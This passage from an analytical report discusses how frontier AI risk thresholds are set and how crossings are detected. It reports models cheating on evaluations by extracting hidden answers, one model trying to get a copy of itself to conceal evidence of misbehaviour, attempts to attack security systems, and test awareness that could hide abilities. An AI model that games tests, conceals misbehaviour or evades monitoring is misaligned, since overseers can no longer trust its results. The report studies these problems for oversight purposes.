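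Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference of $1 billion a year. To bring the figures below that reference, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release gives them. The researchers describe this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

Most of the inputs, apart from the total cost of cybercrime, are the researchers' own assumptions. They chose figures for the ten routes that add up to $500 billion. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, although defenders can use it to detect fraud and repair software. If better defences cancelled 75 percent of the added harm from low-skill, high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. For attacks on corporate networks, the calculation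 uses the 60 percent success rate from the simulation, while another method in the same paper gives 8.4 percent.

The researchers conclude that public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates, but they vary their assumptions one at a time. If cybercrime costs $100 billion, defences cancel all the added low-skill crime and the 8.4 percent figure is right, the total drops to about $0.55 billion. These three assumptions may not all hold at once, but the conclusion is less secure than it looks when each is tested separately.

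Another choice, counting only the extra attempts, makes the estimate too low because it leaves out any improvement by criminals who were already active. In the invented example, the added harm would come out as $80 million instead of $100 million. For phishing, if the existing 80 million attempts also succeeded 12 percent of the time instead of the assumed 10 percent, the damage would grow by another $16 billion.

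The larger problem is that the dollar figures do not show where to put the line. Under these assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, and one that completed it in two of ten attempts, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, would add $55.9 billion. All of these figures are far above the $1 billion reference, so a company that applied it strictly would have needed a threshold well below the capability of any of these models, but the calculation does not identify that level.

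Anterola and colleagues therefore base their lowest cyber threshold on whether a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, so a first completion marks a visible change in ability. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. To prevent one lucky run from triggering it, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the interval they use, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets.

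### Comparing the result with SB 53

The $1 billion reference comes from California's SB 53, which sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The damage must come from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is an annual total. About $50 billion of that total comes from low-skill, high-volume crime, in which a typical successful attack costs victims thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough guide to scale.

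The difference changes how alarming the result is. Successful attacks cost more than $1 billion on average for only two of the ten routes: disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise on a national scale. On the paper's assumptions, AI would add about one successful attack every 380 years across these two routes combined (0.0026 a year). It would also add about one successful supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach many victims through a shared supplier, every three years. These attacks cost $500 million on average, so some might exceed the statutory figure.

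Those low numbers depend on a guess that AI barely helps the most advanced attacks, so they offer little reassurance. The assumptions about the world without AI also look doubtful, because they imply about seven successful attacks a year costing $3 billion or more each, including roughly one costing $10 billion. Yet the 2017 NotPetya attack, at an estimated $10 billion, was still the worst recent example Karnofsky could cite in 2024. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the kind of event that SB 53 covers.

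How much weight to give large disasters is also a question of values. An expected yearly total treats 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each as equal to one $1 billion disaster, but regulators often give large accidents more weight. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear standard under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. SB 53 also gives special weight to large events, but its definition sets no numerical threshold for how likely such an event must be.

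### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

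In a simplified example with invented numbers, a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly, a 1 percent chance of making the weapon and a 10 percent chance of delivering it. The overall chance of success is 0.05 percent. An AI that helped with planning could at most double this to 0.1 percent, while one that helped with making the weapon could raise it up to a hundredfold.

Current evidence suggests that models help most with information and much less with physical work and hands-on skill. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not last, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are making the practical work easier. An attacker may also have several ways to acquire materials or deliver a weapon, so a low chance of success for any one of them understates the overall danger.

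The method fails to produce a threshold for biological attacks because none of the three quantities in the formula can be observed. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed a complete success of the kind the model describes, and the casualties are hypothetical. Researchers can correct a wrong cyber estimate against breach reports, but they have no comparable record for biology.

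Experiments only partly help to set the level. In Anthropic's trials, experts who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 they scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

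Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would like to set if better estimates existed. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and simulations would combine their answers. The threshold would be crossed if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, AI raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. Most of that increase would also have to come from acquiring, formulating and delivering the weapon.

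A multiple is a questionable way to measure an increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that increases should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance and doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance would both meet the proposed condition, though the second adds 10,000 times as much risk. The proposal is also aimed at mass-casualty attacks that would harm far more people than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A company could stay below this threshold while its model made smaller attacks more likely, including some that the law treats as catastrophic.

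### A line for the pace of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead of estimating harm, because there is no precedent on which to base an estimate. They propose a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend, for at least three months, caused by an AI model.

The researchers derive the level from the companies' wording. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to twice the earlier rate, which the researchers treat as lasting a year. If "several months" means three and the two earlier rates are the same, both thresholds amount to 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the normal rate gives 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at twice the rate gives 24. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, so it is compatible with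 either.

The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each company, an assessor divides the rise in score between two leading models by the time between their releases. The threshold is crossed if this rate is at least five times the company's baseline rate and the releases are at least three months apart.

In one test case, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 points on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, compared with a baseline of about 16.4 from two earlier Claude models. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as before, well short of five times. The researchers read the scores from a chart, so these numbers are approximate.

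Of the three proposed thresholds, this one is the easiest for an outsider to check, but it would trigger a response late. A company would have to gain about 20 points in three months to cross it. Its models could improve at four times the earlier rate for a whole year without crossing it, even though that far exceeds Anthropic's doubling. The threshold is this high because the researchers want a minimum that all three companies have already accepted in some form, and such a minimum will tend to be the least demanding one.

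The measure also records progress made before the new model could help with research, so by the time a model crosses the line, the next round of progress may already be faster. A company could delay a release to avoid crossing the line. And a jump in scores may come from more computing power rather than automation, although Anterola and colleagues suggest that unusually fast progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause.

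They insist on taking the baseline rate from a fixed period. If they kept updating it, steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the current rate, and the ratio of the current rate to the baseline might never reach five.

### Which world to compare with

The same problem affects thresholds for misuse, where companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Stelling and colleagues criticise Microsoft for also considering how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models with downloadable weights. This makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies have accepted.

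Suppose yearly harm without AI is $20 million, and the limit is again $50 million of added harm. Three companies release models one after another, each a little more capable than the last.

| Model | Total yearly harm after release | Added since before AI | Added since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Second | $100 million | $80 million | $40 million |
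| Third | $140 million | $120 million | $40 million |

The second model exceeds the limit when compared with a world without AI, but none of the models does when compared with those already on the market, and a fourth or fifth could pass in the same way. The written threshold stays the same while the ability it permits keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), citing Alaga and Chen, calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows without anyone detecting it.

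However, a good argument for the market baseline is that if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and gives up the benefits. Koessler and colleagues also think that, for dangers that existed before AI, a threshold should usually refer to the increase in risk. They leave open whether the baseline should include current AI systems, but they warn against including systems that rivals are expected to release, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

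One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. It gives the market baseline only limited support, because it allows no increase in risk, while the AI version often allows a small increase with each new model. A new model may also be used alongside those already available, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one.

A fixed baseline therefore seems better for setting the level. The market comparison is more useful for deciding whether withholding a particular model would still do any good. Even then, the comparison is strongest for models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them. A rival that runs a dangerous model on its own servers can still restrict access to it.

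The fixed baseline is a world without AI, which becomes harder to observe as AI spreads. Anterola and colleagues describe their $500 billion starting point as a baseline without AI, but the estimate dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. The $500 billion may therefore already include some harm added by AI. A company that wants a fixed baseline should record it early, with a date.

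### Making the uncertainty explicit

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object to yes-or-no thresholds. They propose calculating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability for each state a variable can take. The quality of AI-written messages and the strength of email filters, for example, might both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

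In the first invented example, 2 percent of 3,000 attempts succeeded with AI, which added $100 million of harm, twice the $50 million limit. Suppose that 2 percent was the average of two equally likely success rates, 1 percent and 3 percent. At 1 percent, the model adds $40 million of harm, which is below the limit. At 3 percent, it adds $160 million. If we use only the average, we conclude that the model has crossed the line, but if we consider both rates, there is an even chance that it has.

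Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the true rate is 3 percent as it is if the rate is 1 percent. That result raises the chance that the model is over the limit from 50 percent to 75 percent. The company can see how much the test changed its estimate and whether another test is worth running.

Someone must also decide how probable a crossing has to be before the response is due, a choice that a single number does not show. A cautious regulator might act at 10 percent, while a company that wants to release its model might prefer 90 percent. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety where the possible harm is more serious or irreversible, which would favour acting at a low probability for biological weapons.

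A network can also show which inputs matter most. Analysts change one variable at a time and see how much the result changes, then focus on the variables with the largest effect. They can also work backwards from an intolerable outcome to the combinations of events most likely to produce it. This could help a company set an early-warning level on one of the steps towards the harm, so that the warning comes before the harm becomes likely.

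Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing but do not estimate a threshold, and their evidence shows why one would be hard to calculate. In one study, personalised messages from an automated AI system persuaded 54 percent of recipients to click a link, about the same as messages by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In the same research, an AI model detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. A threshold based only on the click rate would overstate the danger if organisations used such detectors, but it is uncertain how many would use them and how well they would work outside the study.

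The method has other limits. Data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce, experts often disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats that help sell their products. A network also goes out of date unless someone updates both its numbers and its structure. Jackson and colleagues accept that no calculation can determine how much risk society should tolerate.

The cyber estimate's headline figure of $67.90 billion is far more precise than its inputs justify, and ranges would have improved it. Anterola and colleagues left for later the simulations that would show how uncertainty in each input affects the total. Until someone runs them, the estimate can support a case for restricting public access to very capable models, but a company cannot use it to decide at what level of ability the restriction should begin.

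## How a crossing is detected

Developers cannot safely test the most dangerous abilities in full, so they combine several kinds of indirect evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave a detailed example in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's tests and results.

### Proxy tasks, experts and trials

The easiest evidence to gather comes from proxy tasks, which resemble parts of the dangerous work or draw on the same knowledge. For example, OpenAI judged how well its ChatGPT agent could work without supervision by testing it on software repairs and interview questions for OpenAI's own research engineers, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

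One of Anthropic's biology proxies, a pair of long virology tasks, has two cut-offs. A score below 50 percent rules out a crossing of the company's lower weapons threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. A score above 80 percent suggests a crossing, and a score in between means more evidence is needed. Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on one task and 90 percent on the other.

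Anthropic was already applying the safeguards for that lower threshold, so the remaining question was whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the higher one, which concerned substantial help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. To answer it, the company relied mainly on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. More than a dozen specialists found Opus 4.6 useful for summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but they also found that it invented citations and was poor at separating good ideas from implausible ones.

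A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

In a second trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 and the group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. After consulting experts, Anthropic has since lowered the cut-off to 1.8, which it thinks better reflects the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory. That may be right, but the change also more than doubled the gap between the Opus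 4.6 group's average and the cut-off. The two groups' scores are hard to compare because the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 group had three.

### How wide the margin must be

An early-warning level must allow for the progress a developer makes between tests. Suppose a company draws its line at models that can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of task its models can complete doubles every four months. If the company tests every four months, its models could go from just under 20 hours at one test to just under 40 at the next. So 20 hours is the highest warning level that they are sure to trigger before reaching the line. In general, this level is the line divided by 2^(testing interval / doubling time).

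| Time between tests | Warning level if ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37 hours | 34 hours | 28 hours |
| 4 months | 28 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 8 months | 20 hours | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |

These figures assume that the safeguards are ready when the warning comes. If they take another four months to build, the 20-hour warning level falls to 10 hours. Measurement error lowers it further. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, could complete tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, but the plausible range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is slightly more than double the estimate. With a test that imprecise, the company would have to halve its warning level again, to about 5 hours.

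Setting the warning at an eighth of the line would require safeguards for models that are still far from dangerous. Frequent testing is the cheapest way to narrow the margin between the warning and the line, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build safeguards.

Ability can also jump between tests without a new model. In one of Anthropic's research tests, Opus 4.6 made a piece of AI software run 190 times faster using standard tools and 427 times faster using experimental ones. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold improvement represents about 8 hours of expert work, and a 300-fold improvement about 40 hours. The experimental tools moved the same model from just below the 8-hour mark to beyond the 40-hour mark. Most of the margins in the table would not cover a jump that large.

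METR has also built in a margin by judging future models in advance. It concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated research, then checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an increment. The advance judgment covers the time between tests as long as progress stays close to the trend.

### Two kinds of error

A developer can miss a crossing or announce one that has not happened. If it misses one, most of the harm falls on the victims of the model's misuse. If it raises a false alarm, it pays for unneeded safeguards and loses sales, and its customers lose a useful tool. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks on its Astra model could interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

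Governments face a version of the same choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The costs of a false alarm and a missed crossing determine how sure a developer should be before it acts. Suppose a false alarm costs $100 million and a missed crossing costs $10 billion. Acting is worthwhile once the probability of a crossing, multiplied by $10 billion, exceeds the probability of no crossing, multiplied by $100 million, which happens when a crossing is about 1 percent likely. But if the developer would bear only $400 million of the $10 billion itself, its break-even point is 20 percent. Between 1 and 20 percent, stopping is better for society but worse for the developer.

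If a false alarm also costs customers $900 million, society's break-even point rises to about 9 percent. That is still well below the company's, so a developer that weighs only its own costs will tend to act too late.

### From "has not crossed" to "cannot rule out"

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and described the rating as precautionary. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating and described it in almost the same words. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats,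 recommended this precautionary approach to other developers.

This change in wording follows from how the tests work. To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer needs to find a task that any model with the ability could do and show that the model fails it. Once a model passes all the available tasks of this kind, the developer no longer has evidence that the ability is absent, but it may have little evidence that the ability is present. Until a harder test shows whether the model has the ability, "cannot rule out" is the accurate description. If a missed crossing would do far more harm than a false alarm, being unable to rule out the ability is also reason enough to act.

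The phrase fits a 2 percent chance of a crossing as well as a 90 percent chance, so outsiders can't tell whether a precautionary rating reflects a serious worry or a gap in the tests. A developer could inform them better by publishing even a rough probability.

OpenAI used the phrase again for Astra. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can do either of two things:

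- find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The company based its statement on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary internal tests, and paused some work on Astra as a result.

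By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

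OpenAI could settle the cyber question in 25 days because researchers can test the ability almost directly by safely attacking their own computers. No equivalent test exists for biological weapons, so a precautionary rating in biology can last much longer.

### When the tests run out

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on so many tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule much out. It scored close to 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and largely saturated the automated biology tests for the higher weapons threshold. It scored 60 percent on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, while biologists with PhDs who tried some of them scored 14 percent. Anthropic did not know what score would indicate danger.

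The same thing happened with automated AI research. Under the policy then in force, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

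METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this survey evidence inadequate. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so employees who saw a 40 percent chance and a 1 percent chance would have given the same answer. Employees could see the survey's purpose from its title and introduction. Only the five with worrying answers received follow-up questions, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short. METR added that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

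METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through automated research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field. Evidence from public use is useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" and prepared a report on its potential for sabotage, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. It also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own testing software. The company considered the risk small for this model, but a model that was hiding an ability could exploit such an arrangement.

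A developer without a good test can also compare a new model with one already assessed. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in assessing the first model carries over to the second.

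### Cheating and test awareness

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tests comprise over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR (2026) ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

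| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The first estimate would put the model well below the hypothetical 40-hour line, and the other two would put it above. The last is not far below the two-month horizon at which one proposal would halt development.

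Each rule has some merit. A model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, and then the usual rule would understate its ability. Leaving out these attempts removes the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for getting around restrictions, which is a worrying ability but different from being able to do the task.

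METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. That is probably the best available inference, but because it relies partly on the trend, it is least reliable for a model that departs from the trend, which is the kind of model a threshold is most needed to catch.

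Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI could see and report this behaviour, because it suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour. It warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might simply have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI later reported one such drop in simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the change to better alignment, which may be the whole explanation,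 but a model that recognised the test would produce the same result.

### What a laboratory trial can show

In the largest physical test of whether AI helps novices with biology, the effect was much smaller than the written tests suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

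The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

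Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Novices may also not know what to ask a model or notice when its answer is wrong, and the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

Written tests miss these difficulties. On a virology exam with images, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent, while human experts average 22 percent. The score shows that the model has knowledge an expert adviser would need, but is weak evidence of whether a novice could use that knowledge. Before the trial, even subject experts and skilled forecasters overestimated the effect, predicting that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the central tasks, compared with 12 percent of the other group.

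The trial does not show that the alarms of 2025 were false. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out a doubling, which is the factor that Anterola and colleagues suggest for a biology threshold.

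Laboratory trials are also slow. The results of this one appeared about six months after the work ended, by which time developers had released stronger models. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether a novice could complete a whole project. Written tests are fast enough to run before each release, and a low score is good evidence that an ability is missing. Trials are probably best used to show how much a high score means, which would require repeating the trials with newer models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

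### Who judges, and with what access

At Anthropic, the teams that test a model write a report, and another internal team criticises it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. They also lead the company that wants to sell the model, so when they weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a missed crossing, they have a reason to require more evidence of danger than the public would.

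Anthropic also lacks some of the information it needs. It acknowledges that it has a limited understanding of who might build a biological weapon and what they can already do, partly because it cannot see restricted information. For nuclear risks, it relies on an American government agency that tests its models and shares only general results. Governments know more about attackers but get little time with each model. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week for its biology red-teaming of Opus 4.6. It and the British AI Security Institute were also to receive a lightly redacted copy of Anthropic's report on the model's abilities.

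Private evaluators have gained considerable access, which a government trying to judge a rival country's project would not have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited written reasoning and information about internal incidents. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on secret information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

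When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on automated research, Anthropic had the broader right to veto publication of the review. It did not use the veto or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. An evaluator that a company can silence is still better than none, but a finding that triggers a costly response should come from someone who can publish it without the company's permission.

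Access to the model alone may not be enough to detect a crossing. METR argues that a traditional test before release cannot show whether training has taught a model to evade its developer's monitoring. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to check that.

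## What makes a line easy to evade

If a line is badly placed or badly worded, a developer or a rival state can gain most of the forbidden ability without triggering the response, even when the tests are good and the judges are independent. Governments have long faced this problem in trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Altman and Miller (2017) used that history in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* to develop a theory of how states choose red lines and how other states get around them.

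### Four weaknesses

In this theory, a red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. Each weakness allows a different kind of evasion.

| Weakness | What is wrong with the line | How a state evades it | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing important changes at that point | Passes it in small steps | A 5 percent limit on uranium enrichment |
| Imprecise | The wording leaves a grey area | Acts in the grey area and disputes the meaning | A promise of "peaceful" use |
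| Unverifiable | Others can't tell whether anyone has crossed it | Crosses it in secret | A ban on centrifuge plants, which are easy to hide |
| Incomplete | It blocks only some routes to the goal | Takes another route | Controls on plutonium that neglect uranium |

These weaknesses are matters of degree, and one line can have several. Altman and Miller also caution that the violation of a weak line doesn't prove that its weakness was the cause. A government that badly wants a bomb may cross even a well-drawn line.

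India took advantage of an imprecise line. Canada had supplied the reactor that made India's plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. When India set off a nuclear device in 1974, it called the explosion peaceful. The claim was not absurd, because engineers in several countries were then seriously considering nuclear explosions for mining and excavation, but the same device could have destroyed a city. Lebovic notes in *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) that the world reacted more mildly than it did to India's openly military tests in 1998, so the wording may have done more to soften the response than to make the test possible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had already closed this gap for its members by covering "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, but India had not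 joined.

Israel promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, during negotiations over the sale of F-4 fighter jets to Israel, American officials asked what "introduce" meant. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, suggested that a country introduced a weapon only once it had tested it and made it known. The Americans thought possession was enough. Rabin's reading allowed Israel to build a stockpile without breaking its promise, and Israel did acquire one without an acknowledged test.

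Even in hindsight, two standard datasets on nuclear history disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia pursued nuclear weapons or only explored the idea. A red line at "pursuing" a weapon would have been hard to enforce against any of them.

### Points that everyone already recognises

Altman and Miller build on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s. He argued that limits hold best where both sides already see a difference in kind. A ban on all poison gas in war is simple, for example, but a rule that allows some gas raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and neither side has an obvious place to stop. Schelling compared evading a limit in small steps to what a child does when told to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and never does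 anything very different from what his parents have just tolerated.

A nuclear test is a line that everyone recognises. Lebovic, drawing on the political scientist Jacques Hymans, explains that a test shows even distant observers unmistakably that a country can build a nuclear weapon. Earlier signs are more ambiguous. Japan, for instance, has built up material usable in weapons without deciding to make them. Critics answer that Israel never needed a test and that a country could move quickly from a test to a hidden arsenal. Lebovic thinks Israel's case may be unique, and that most countries would still need a long process of trial and error after their first test. Even so, waiting for a test means acting late, and a test is not always easy to verify. Experts still dispute whether a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979 was an Israeli test.

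A point can also become widely recognised through habit. Officials have long treated 20 percent enrichment as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, so a country that passes it attracts attention, even though nothing physical changes there. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may be gaining recognition in the same way. The number is arbitrary, but California and New York have both adopted it, and each new law that uses it makes a different number harder to justify.

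*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* uses a thought experiment to show why an arbitrary limit can be worth defending. Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent more murderous. He might reasonably accept one pill, but each pill will make the next easier to accept, until he becomes a killer. His best option may be to commit in advance to stop at some arbitrary point, such as 95 percent of his original self.

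An AI company faces a milder version of this problem when it engages in the motivated reasoning that an advance commitment is meant to prevent. An arbitrary line chosen beforehand can help, but only if the company still treats the line as special when it reaches it.

### When ability rises smoothly

AI thresholds are especially likely to look arbitrary because ability tends to rise gradually. In the earlier hypothetical, the line is set at software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. A model that manages 41 hours is hardly more dangerous than one that manages 39, yet halting its development might cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. If the company lets the 41-hour model pass, it will have no better reason to stop one that manages 43.

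Choosing a different measure doesn't necessarily help. In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, Karl von Wendt (2022) asked what a global law against dangerous AI should say. He suggested seven properties that might make a system dangerous, including the breadth of its abilities, knowledge of the world and awareness of its own place in it. All seven are matters of degree, and he expected grey areas of increasing danger rather than a sharp boundary. He also thought the danger could begin well before AI matched people at most tasks.

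An arbitrary numerical limit can be hard to enforce because a small step over it is easy to overlook. In 1984 the United States told Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Pakistan went past this limit, but the United States did not cut off aid until 1990. The choice of number was only part of the reason, since Washington also wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

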